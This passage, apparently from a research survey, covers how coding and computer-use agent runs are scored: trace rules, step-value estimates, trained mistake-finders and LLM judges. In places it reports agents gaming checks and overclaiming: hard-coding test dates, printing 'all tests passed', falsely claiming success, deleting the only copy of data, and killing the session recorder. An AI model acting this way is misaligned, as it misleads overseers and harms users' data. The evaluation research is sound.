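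The reply works well for proofs and for many patches. It is weaker where the run itself has effects. If an agent issues a refund without the required confirmation, a correct final database doesn't undo that, and the confirmation was arguably part of the task. The reply also fails when another model will imitate the run. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on the passing trajectories with the lowest trace scores left a model worse than no fine-tuning did. Even someone who cares only about the result may find the record of the run useful, because the check may be wrong. The 41 partial fixes in *AgentLens* had all passed their tests, and they stood out because the agent hadn't done part of what other successful runs did.

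## Execution traces as evidence for scoring an attempt

A model can use an execution trace, like the one that exposed the partial fixes in *AgentLens*, to write the next version of a program, but the trace can also be used to score an attempt directly. The quality of that score depends on which parts of the trace count as evidence.

### Separating the trace from the narration

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use about the smallest record that still works. For each tool call they store

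cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i),

where nᵢ is the name of the tool, aᵢ its arguments, rᵢ the result and i the position in the run. The model also writes a thought before each call, which they leave out. In the constructed case, D's confident summary disappears, while its two failing tests stay.

The separation isn't perfect, because the model writes the arguments to its tool calls. An agent can put narration into a code comment, or run a command that prints "all tests passed", which the trace then records as a result. A check that searches the output for "passed" would accept that line, so the check also needs to cover which command produced the output. A judge that also reads the agent's thoughts can be influenced by them.

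### Rules about the sequence of events

Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G φ means that φ holds at every position from here to the end, and F φ means that φ holds now or at some later position. A useful rule for coding agents would be

G(edit → F passing test),

or in words, a passing test run must follow every edit sooner or later.

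A's trace has three positions: a call to next_day, the edit and the test run. The first and third aren't edits, so the rule holds there automatically. The second is an edit, and the test run after it passes, so the rule holds for the whole trace. No passing run follows the edit in D's trace, so D breaks the rule. B satisfies it because its special cases make both tests pass.

A set of rules becomes a score through weights:

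C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules).

AgentLTL weights six kinds of rule: the overall order of calls (4), the order of particular pairs (3), the number of calls (3), the choice of branch (2), arguments copied from the prompt (1.5) and exact arguments (1). With one rule of each kind, the weights total 14.5. A run that breaks only the overall-order rule scores 1 − 4/14.5 = 0.72, and one that breaks only the exact-argument rule scores 0.93. Equal weights would give both runs 0.83. The logic doesn't determine the weights, so the score partly reflects its author's opinion of which faults matter.

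Programs can check some rules while the agent is still working. The rule "No refund before the customer confirms" fails as soon as the agent tries to issue an early refund, so the harness can block the call. Checks during a run can also save money by stopping failing runs early. The rule about edits can't fail before the run ends, because a passing test may still come.

### How a rule and a judge can agree on 77.6% of traces almost by chance

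Elkoussy and Perez compared one of their rules with a judge that reads traces. They used 1,917 valid traces from three models answering questions about which file defines a given function or class in 16 Python repositories. The rule requires every file path, function and identifier in the final answer to appear in a file that the agent opened. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every claim.

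The rule and the judge gave the same verdict on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The two figures differ because both verifiers rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. If they had accepted at those rates independently of each other, they would both have accepted 1.3% of answers and both rejected 74.0%, and so agreed on about 75.4%. Therefore

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

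The percentages that Elkoussy and Perez report don't fit their conclusion that the judge treats the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition. If the judge had accepted only answers that satisfied the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed on 85.5% of traces. The actual figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so the rule rejected roughly three in five of the answers that the judge accepted. Directory listings may explain some of these disagreements. The rule doesn't count a path that the agent saw in a listing but never opened, while the judge's instructions allow evidence from any tool result.

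The rule can also be too lenient. A refusal satisfies it because a refusal names nothing to check. When the prompt told models to state only what they had read, 91.7% of the Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answers that satisfied the rule were refusals. An agent can also open the wrong file, name it in the answer and pass. Low agreement between the rule and a judge doesn't show which is wrong, and the comparison didn't cover the rules about order.

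### Estimating what a step is worth

A rule only covers events its author thought of. Another approach is to measure how much each step changed the agent's chance of success. After step t, save the state of the environment, run the agent onward from there K times, and take the share of those runs that succeed:

V(t) = successes / K.

The worth of step t is then V(t) − V(t − 1).

Suppose D's agent has just reproduced the date bug. Five of eight runs continued from this state succeed, so V = 0.625. The agent then edits the wrong line. Two of eight runs continued from the new state succeed, because the agent reads the failing tests and undoes the edit, so V = 0.25. The edit's score is the change in V, −0.375. Simply labeling the edit "wrong" would not show that the agent sometimes recovers from it.

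With only eight runs from each state, the standard error of this difference is about 0.23, so −0.375 could be due to chance. A hundred runs from each state would reduce the standard error to about 0.065, but would take a lot of computation. Even eight runs from each step of a 30-step attempt add up to 240 partial runs. The method also needs an environment that can be restored, which rules out steps such as sending a real email. Any errors in the final check also affect the scores. Once B has hard-coded the test dates, nearly every run from that point passes the tests, so the hard-coding step would get a high score.

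Temporal-difference learning is much cheaper because it needs no extra runs. It trains a model to predict the value of each step from the value of the step after it, starting from the known result at the end. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a critic trained in this way. As Wang (2025) explains in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the last step gets a target of 1 if the attempt passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Each earlier step gets

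r_t = 0.99 × r_{t+1}.

In a successful 50-step attempt, the first step has a target of 0.61 and the last has a target of 1. In a failed attempt, every step has a target of 0, including the good ones.

Within a single attempt, these targets don't show which steps helped. In a successful run, a pointless detour gets a slightly higher target than the useful step before it. The critic can learn the difference only from many attempts, because situations that usually lead to success get higher targets on average.

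Using this critic to pick from five attempts raised OpenHands' score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4% in April 2025. Newer models now beat both figures with a single attempt, but the 5.8-point gain from selection was substantial. The gain isn't direct evidence that the step values are accurate, because Wang used the critic to choose between complete attempts and left the use of its intermediate values for later work.

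### Training a model to find the mistake

People can also label individual steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used such labels to train its small verifier, Scout. A step counts as a mistake if it commits the agent to something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from a solution. Reading an irrelevant file doesn't count. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For the coding and terminal runs, the annotators also checked the labels of all the other steps against existing datasets.

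The first mistake matters most because later ones often follow from it. In the coding runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. Counting wrong steps would therefore partly measure how long the agent continued after its first error.

The labels didn't include reasons, so Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. It received each run with the labels attached and analysed every step, trying again until its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses and then trained with GRPO. On a run with mistakes, the main part of its reward was

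R_c × R_i,

where R_c is the share of correct steps it left unflagged and R_i the share of wrong steps it caught. If the reward had been the average of the two, a model could have earned 0.5 by calling every step correct. The product gives that strategy 0. This part had a weight of 0.7, and a correct verdict on the whole run earned the other 0.3.

Large general-purpose models are poor at finding the first mistake in a run. None of the six tested found the exact step in more than 26.8% of coding runs or 32.3% of terminal runs, though they often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of the coding runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

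Scout assigns each attempt a probability of being correct and selects the one with the highest probability. The Terminal-Bench attempts came from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each task. All three selectors below chose from these attempts.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Picked by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
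| Picked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Picked by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's lead on Terminal-Bench is large in percentage points but amounts to about five of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 78.2% on a similar pool of three attempts per task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with no extra training. Single attempts in that pool averaged 76.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 84.4%. These results show little sign that training on mistakes helped with selection on SWE-bench.

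Scout's training runs came from the same two benchmark families as these selection tests, so it may have been trained on other attempts at some of the same tasks. The test of finding mistakes, however, used runs that were not in its training data. BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is the better test of selection because Scout had no training on scientific work. Using Scout to select among 16 attempts per task raised success there from 50.1% to 53.2%, a much smaller gain than on Terminal-Bench.

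### Whether people and models agree about progress

Both step values and mistake labels assume that a step can be judged on its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of 305 long tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They divide each task into about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether it completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's answers.

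The scores below are macro-F1 against the final human labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Sol and Luna, the largest and smallest GPT-5.6 models, both ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| Question about the step | Human | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
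| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The models recognise a completed subgoal nearly as well as people do but are much worse at recognising progress. The gap may be wider than it looks, because the progress score counts only steps where the judge answered the first two questions correctly.

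Wang and colleagues suggest that progress is more subjective. If an agent adds a feature and introduces a bug in the same edit, for instance, a person could reasonably say that the step helped or that it didn't. But people agreed with one another far more than the models agreed with them, so ambiguity can't fully explain why the models' judgments differed from people's. For now, counting completed subgoals looks like a safer way to score a partial run than asking a model whether each step helped.

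Asking for a running score has a similar problem. Kwok and colleagues had a model score Terminal-Bench runs after each step. The rank correlation between score and step number was 0.848 in successful runs and 0.769 in failed ones. They present the score as a measure of progress, but it must partly measure how much work the agent has done, because it rises almost as steadily in failed runs. Failed runs may still end with lower scores, since rank correlation ignores the size of the scores.

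### Good runs that fail and flawed runs that succeed

Scoring the process is a sensible way to predict the result only if well-executed runs tend to produce good results. The 2,518 annotated runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* allow a direct check. The agent solved the task despite a marked mistake in 343 of them, and it failed in another 588 although the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

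Finding the first mistake perfectly would not be enough to identify the successful runs. Based on the published counts, a verifier that found every marked mistake and accepted only the runs without one would accept about 70% of the solved runs and 43% of the failed ones, for an AUC of about 0.64. On coding tasks, it would accept 56% of the solved runs and 50% of the failed ones, which is barely better than guessing. Some of the failed runs may contain correct work that faulty tests rejected, as happened to C. In others, the failure built up through several weak decisions.

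An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake depends heavily on the environment. Agents recovered from about three-quarters of first mistakes in coding tasks but from fewer than one in five in terminal tasks. The paper attributes this to feedback, since a failing test or an error message can expose a coding mistake that the agent's reasoning missed. Within each domain, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to the agent's chance of recovery. A mistake in a trace is therefore much stronger evidence of failure in a terminal task than in a coding task.

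Fixed rules can penalize correct attempts that take an unusual route. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks built from simple arithmetic tools, with rules derived from one reference run per task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but satisfied the rule on overall order only 15.3% of the time, while Qwen3-Next-80B satisfied it 68.6% of the time but got only 43.3% of the answers right. Models may break the rule partly because they combine calls that the reference run makes one at a time, which doesn't necessarily harm the answer. Compliance with the rules was still informative, with a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy across 84 combinations of model and task type.

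It helps to separate rules that state a requirement from rules that only describe one good route. Confirmation before a refund is a requirement, but if the reference run just happened to open one file before another, opening them in the opposite order is not a mistake.

Runs with correct results can also do serious harm. In one run that its benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. A safety audit of the annotated runs found between 3 and 14 solved runs with an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model did the auditing. Process scores can miss these actions as well, because a destructive step may be a sensible way to finish the task. Of the 65 unsafe actions that one auditor flagged across all runs, 54% were in steps that the human annotators had labelled correct, and a keyword search would have missed 77%. In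 another run with a correct result, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of an OSWorld-Pro task but spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions.

### What the trace leaves out

Even a complete log contains only what the agent's commands displayed, which may be much less than what they changed. In the constructed case, "saved" shows that an edit reached the disk, but the log doesn't show the state of the rest of the project. C's trace includes the new error message, because the agent typed it, but not the hidden test that still expects the old wording. An agent may also change a server's configuration file and print the new setting without restarting the server, which keeps using the old one. Screenshots have the same limitation because they show only the open windows.

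A missing check is particularly easy to overlook. In one task examined by Kwok and colleagues, the agent had to write a faster version of a slow database query that returned the same results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it built a new database and never compared the queries on the supplied one. The trace of the failed run therefore doesn't show whether the new query returned the right rows from the supplied database, which decided whether the attempt succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated both runs from 1 to 5, it gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

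The end of a failed run often looks normal too. Annotators labelled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs used in Scout. A verifier that reads only the last few steps would find no error in most of these runs.

The harness can fill some of these gaps by running its own commands after the agent stops, for example to list every changed file, query the database or restart the server and test it. These commands reveal state that the trace would otherwise miss, although someone still has to decide which state matters. The recording also needs protection. In one of the audited runs, the agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

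## Model-written critiques and how they become a choice

Once the harness has collected its evidence, something has to weigh it, and where no fixed rule covers the case this is usually a judge model. Its critique can take four forms: a yes-or-no verdict, a numerical score, answers to a rubric, or free prose. The table shows an invented critique of candidate C in each form. (C fixed the date function but also changed the wording of an error message.)

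| Form | What the judge might write about C | How it becomes a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | YES | compare the probabilities of YES |
| Score | 4 out of 5 | compare the scores or their expected values |
| Rubric | Handles every year end: yes. Changes nothing else: no. Passes its last test run: yes. | add up the weighted answers |
| Prose | The year now rolls over correctly, but the rewrite also changes an error message. Restore the old wording. | have a model turn it into a verdict, a score or a choice between two candidates |

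Judges often combine these forms, for example by writing an analysis and then a verdict.

### Turning a yes or no into a score

A bare verdict only sorts candidates into two piles. If the judge answers YES for three of them, the harness has to pick among the three at random. But a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the harness can look at the position of the verdict and compute

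r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

This is the score that the judge trained by Jain and colleagues returns. They took it from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. The denominator matters because the model may put some of its probability on other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. The scores of the constructed judge could have come from these probabilities:

| Candidate | P(YES) | P(NO) | r |
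|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Bare verdicts would leave A, C and D tied, and choosing by P(YES) alone would pick D, which is wrong. The formula picks A.

The score r can be read as the chance that a candidate is correct only if the verifier's training data had the same success rate as the agent. The SWE-Gym verifier learned from 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories, so even a perfectly trained version would give the odds for a pool in which half the attempts succeed. If the agent really succeeds 20% of the time, those odds need multiplying by 0.2/0.8. A score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, then corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct. The correction changes no rankings, but without it a cut-off for training data would let in far more wrong trajectories than the scores suggest.

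The SWE-Gym verifier raised its agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0% by choosing among 16 attempts at each task. An oracle that picked a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 42.8%.

### Adding up a rubric

If criterion c of a rubric has weight w_c, and the judge gives a candidate s_c on it, from 0 to 1, the total is

S = Σ w_c s_c / Σ w_c.

Here is a short rubric for the date bug, with the answers a careful judge might give:

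| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles every year end, including untested ones | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes its last test run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

This ranks both correct candidates above both wrong ones, which neither the test suite nor the single-score judge did. D's confident summary is also less likely to mislead, since no criterion covers it. However, the ranking depends mostly on someone having written the first criterion and given it a weight of 3. With equal weights, B and C tie at 0.67. If "changes nothing else" had the weight of 3 and the other two had 1, B would beat C by 0.8 to 0.4.

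The harness can use the yes-or-no formula to get a probability for each criterion and sum those instead of 0s and 1s. Either a person or a model can write the rubric. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model explores the repository before writing the rubric.

Zou and colleagues trained a small model to score an agent's next action before the agent takes it, and to compare alternatives when the score is low. One version wrote only a score, while another wrote a rubric and then gave the score in a separate call. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the success rate was 76.93% with the score-only version and 77.20% with the rubric version. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 73.20% and 74.27%. The larger gap is about five tasks in 500, roughly the variation between runs, so any benefit from writing the rubric looks modest.

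### Using the whole scale

Suppose a judge scores candidates from 1 to 5 and assigns A probabilities of 0.05 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.45 for a 5. For D, the probabilities are 0.20 for a 2, 0.30 for a 3 and 0.50 for a 4. The most likely score for both is 4, so they tie if the harness uses only the judge's answer. Their expected scores, which weight each level by its probability, are 4.4 for A and 3.3 for D. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally describes how taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same number.

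*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using a judge's expected score with using its likeliest score, testing four judge models on pairs of chat answers that people had ranked. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o as judge, the likeliest scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and on those pairs the expected score favoured the better answer 72% of the time. If a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties adds about 3.7 points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.22), which is nearly all of the 4.0-point gain from using the expected score.

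An expected score still discards how the judge's probability is spread across the possible scores. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gives the same expected score as one that puts all of it on 3. *JudgeMoE* (2026) therefore combines the full distributions of several judges before computing a single score.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok and colleagues built a complete selection method from expected scores. Their judge, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the task and two trajectories together and rates each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters rather than numbers so that the harness can read a probability for each one. The score of trajectory τ on task x is

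R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g),

where v_g is the token for level g and φ(v_g) is its value as a number. The innermost sum is the expected score from one reading. The other two sums average over C criteria and K repeated readings.

The judge checks a coding agent's trajectory against three criteria: whether it meets every requirement, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Given pairs of Terminal-Bench trajectories, one correct and one wrong, the judge ranked 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly using a single criterion and 78.3% using all three. Going from one reading to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Repetition averages out random variation between readings, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

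The method next rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and converts each pair into a preference:

P(τᵢ beats τⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

With the constructed scores, A beats D with "probability" 0.525 and beats B with "probability" 0.599. Since the scores differ by at most 1, no preference can exceed 0.731, even if the judge is certain. These numbers are fine for ranking, but they aren't real chances of being correct.

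Because the judge sees two trajectories at a time, a candidate's score can change with its opponent. The thorough solution is to compare every pair, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 candidates. At the usual settings of three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison involves 24 readings. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with a pivot tournament:

1. Arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. This takes N comparisons. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a judge's preference for one position tends to cancel out.
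2. Average each candidate's preferences and make the k best candidates the pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with every pivot, which takes k(N − k) comparisons, and the pivots with one another, which takes k(k − 1)/2.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

The total number of comparisons is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2. For N = 20 and k = 3, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74. The actual number is usually a little lower because the method doesn't repeat comparisons already made in the ring. The averages aren't fully comparable, because the pivots are compared with every other candidate while the others are compared mostly with pivots. This favours the pivots, which does little harm if the best candidate is among them.

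In a test on Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.64% of the time. The tournament with three pivots reached 66.17% using 4,723 comparisons, and comparing every pair reached 67.42% using 13,111. The tournament therefore achieved over 90% of the gain with about a third of the comparisons.

There was less to gain with a stronger agent. Choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more tasks out of 89, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. Zou and colleagues also used this method when they measured small gains from selection with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but they used each agent's own model as the judge.

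### Why finer scores help without new evidence

An ordinary judge that reported only its likeliest score tied on 27% of the Terminal-Bench comparisons. The expected score never tied. As Kwok and colleagues increased G from 1 to 20, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. (A scale with one level couldn't rank anything, so G = 1 presumably means reading only the likeliest token.)

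The judge receives the same trajectories in either case, but rounding to the likeliest score hides a slight preference already present in its probabilities. Kwok and colleagues also divided the average score gap between correct and wrong trajectories by the standard deviation of that gap, and this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal curve, that increase would add less than one point of accuracy, so most of the 4.4-point gain probably came from breaking ties.

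Some of that gain may come from how ties are scored. Kwok and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the correct trajectory gets the higher score, which suggests that a tie counts as a miss. In one of their tests, GPT-5.5's whole-number scores were right on 74.9% of pairs and tied on 10.9%. If ties do count as misses, breaking them with a coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 80.4%.

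The database-query task from the previous section offers a fairer comparison, though it's a single example. On the five-level scale, the judge's most likely score produced a tie in 88 of 100 runs and favoured the correct trajectory in the other 12, so breaking ties by coin toss would give 56 correct choices on average. The expected score on the same scale chose correctly in 69 runs, and on a 20-level scale in 77. The ties therefore hid a real preference for the correct trajectory, but a weak one, since the finer scores put the wrong trajectory first in 31 and 23 runs. If a judge has missed the decisive flaw altogether, a finer score will still rank one trajectory first, but that ranking will be very weak evidence of which one is correct.

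### How a critic learns to judge

Hu and Chong trained the SWE-Critix models specifically for judging, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. The labels came from unit-test results in the CoderForge-Preview corpus. After removing trajectories that were too long or had no patch, they set aside a random 20% of the issues, with all their trajectories, for testing, so the critic couldn't score well by memorizing issues from training.

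The supervised stage used 10,390 trajectories, in pairs of one passing and one failing attempt at the same issue. GPT-5.5 compared the attempts in each pair and wrote what each did, which kinds of mistake it made, and why it succeeded or failed. Comparing both attempts makes it easier to identify the step that determined the outcome. Hu and Chong then edited each analysis to discuss a single trajectory, because the finished critic would receive only one. They trained the critic to write the analysis followed by YES or NO.

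The reinforcement stage used roughly 109,000 more trajectories, half of them passing. These had test results but no written analyses. The model wrote eight critiques of each trajectory. A critique earned +1 if its verdict matched the test results and −1 otherwise, regardless of the content of its analysis. GRPO used these rewards to update the model.

| | Starting model | After supervised stage | After reinforcement stage |
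|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 66% | 78% |
| Passing trajectories accepted | 85% | 67% | 85% |
| Failing trajectories rejected | under 1% | 62% | 64% |

Accuracy is misleading for the middle column, because about 66% of the test trajectories had passed and a program that always answers YES would also score 66%. The supervised stage did teach the model to tell passes from failures. The starting model hardly did this, answering NO to just 68 of 43,445 trajectories. Reinforcement learning then cut the share of passing trajectories that the model rejected from 33% to 15%, but the share of failures it accepted barely changed, from 38% to 36%.

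Its accuracy also varies by source. It was 82% on trajectories from SWE-smith but 62% on those from R2E-Gym, where answering YES every time would have scored 68%. Every trajectory came from the same agent, and Hu and Chong have not yet tested how well the critic picks the best of several attempts.

The mix of agents in a critic's training data can make a large difference to its performance. When the SWE-Gym verifier was trained only on runs by Claude and GPT models, the success rate of the runs it picked from eight attempts levelled off at around 22%. Adding runs by the agent it was meant to judge raised this to 27%. A critic probably needs training on the kinds of mistake made by the agent it judges.

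### What a number leaves out

The prose critique of C includes the reason for marking it down, the location of the problem and a remedy, all of which the score of 0.7 leaves out. Another candidate might also score 0.7 because it fails for leap years, which would take far more work to fix than restoring one line of text in C. Losing this detail may not matter when the harness is picking one finished attempt, because it needs only the ranking of the attempts, but it matters a great deal if the agent can use the critique to revise its work on another try.

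A written critique is also easier to check than a score, provided it is specific. If a judge writes that D's last test run shows two failures, a person or a program can look at the log, but there's no similar way to check a score of 0.2. A vague critique such as "the code has a logical error" is about as hard to check as a number.

Converting a written critique to a score can lose its most important point. In the database-query task, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably wrote in its reasoning that the failed attempt had skipped the decisive comparison. But it described the difference in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner", and the scores were usually equal. A person reading that reasoning could have picked the right attempt.

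### Whether the written reason produced the score

A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it, so many judges write the reason first. Several experiments suggest that what they write does affect the result, but two studies disagree about whether it helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judgments became less consistent when judges were told to give their verdicts without an explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when judges gave scores and the harness used the expected value, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Writing an explanation narrowed the spread of the scores, perhaps because it committed the judge to one line of argument and removed its earlier uncertainty.

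A test by Kwok and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so they gave its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with the task and both trajectories, and took the scores from Gemini. With one reading per pair, Gemini ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% without GPT-5.5's reasoning. Neither figure includes ties, so the gain must come from the added reasoning.

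A reason can affect the verdict without being a good reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Bad reasoning rarely led to a right answer in mathematics, but a choice between two answers can be right by luck half the time. The flaw rates may be too high, because the test compared each critique with one written by a person, and a valid reason that the person hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw.

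Training a judge only to make correct choices can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human experts' explanations into separate points and measured what share of those points a judge's reasons matched. The share was 25% for an untrained judge and 21% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct choices. One-sided praise, in which the judge commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of its reasons to 62%. A second judge earned a reward only if its choice was right, and the size of the reward depended on how well its reasons matched the experts'. This judge matched 37% of the experts' points and also chose more accurately on two separate benchmarks. The two judges chose almost equally well during training, so comparing their choices would not have revealed that their reasons were diverging.

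SWE-Critix's reinforcement stage also rewards only the verdict, so its analyses could drift in the same way. Two things may limit this drift: the model first learns from detailed analyses of real attempts, and a penalty then discourages it from moving too far from what it learned. Hu and Chong plan to study the quality of its reasoning but have not done so. Rewarding good reasons directly is harder because it requires a way to recognise them. When Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether critiques were sound, it agreed with human labels on 49% of a small sample. Agreement rose to 86% when it could compare the main points with a human critique.

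An alternative is to make the judge record its evidence before it scores anything. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, with labels naming the kind of system that had supposedly written each one. The labels were false at first and then corrected. Judges that gave a verdict followed by an explanation changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the correction, although the summaries were the same. In a second version, the judge first had to write notes quoting the texts, which it could not edit, and then base its scores on those notes alone. The verdict changed in only 5% to 22% of cases. For an agent's trajectory, the notes could quote commands and their outputs, and a program could check these quotations against the log before the judge gives its score.

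## Where model judges go wrong on agent trajectories

Making a judge quote its evidence helps only if the judge gives that evidence more weight than the agent's own account of the run. Candidate D is a good test because its summary reports success although its last test run failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment shows that it hasn't.

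### Confident claims of success

Advani started with 9,876 public trajectories by eight models on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 ended in the wrong state. A program searched the last message of each failed run for certain phrases. If the message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, and admitted no problem, the run counted as a false success. If the message only admitted failure or handed the customer over to a person, the run counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, with 361 runs left unclear. Human labels agreed with the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

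On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels didn't depend on wording. Advani compared these records with the results of the benchmark's tests. Of the 1,879 runs that had a record and failed the tests, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425.

Five judge models tried to distinguish about 95 false successes on τ²-bench from about 105 real ones, using five different prompts. The best AUC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Sonnet's AUC was 0.632 when it received the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never saw. Advani concludes that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. However, the prompt with the specification seems to have kept the closing message, so the two prompts differ in more than one way. Sonnet's AUC with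 the plain prompt was 0.576, so adding the specification helped about as much as removing the message. With so few trajectories, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04. The effect of the specification is therefore uncertain, but Sonnet judged poorly with or without it.

The judges also rated honest failures worse than false successes. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the honest failure got the worse score in 70% to 82% of pairs (an AUC of 0.18 to 0.30). Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that considered only task completion would have had an AUC of about 0.5. This also weakens the AppWorld result, where the judges' best AUC was 0.537, because that test contained no real successes and a perfect judge of completion would also have had an AUC of about 0.5.

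A second version of D could have the same patch and the same two failing tests, but an honest summary: "I couldn't fix this, and two tests still fail." On Advani's evidence, a judge would usually score this version lower than the original. A harness that submits the highest-scoring attempt would then favour the one that overclaims.

Honest failures and false successes may differ in more than their wording, so a cleaner test changes only the closing message. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which flipped about 20% to 25% of verdicts. Removing the closing message raised the AUC of four of the five judges, but the average gain across all five was only 0.03. Confident wording does mislead judges, but they still do badly when the closing message is removed, perhaps because it is hard for them to work out from a long log whether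 a refund went through.

Advani also trained simple classifiers on word counts, which reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks but only 0.67 to 0.70 when transferred between airline and retail customers. When each method flags 10% of runs for human review, Advani reports that a classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is biased against the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

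### Order, length and family

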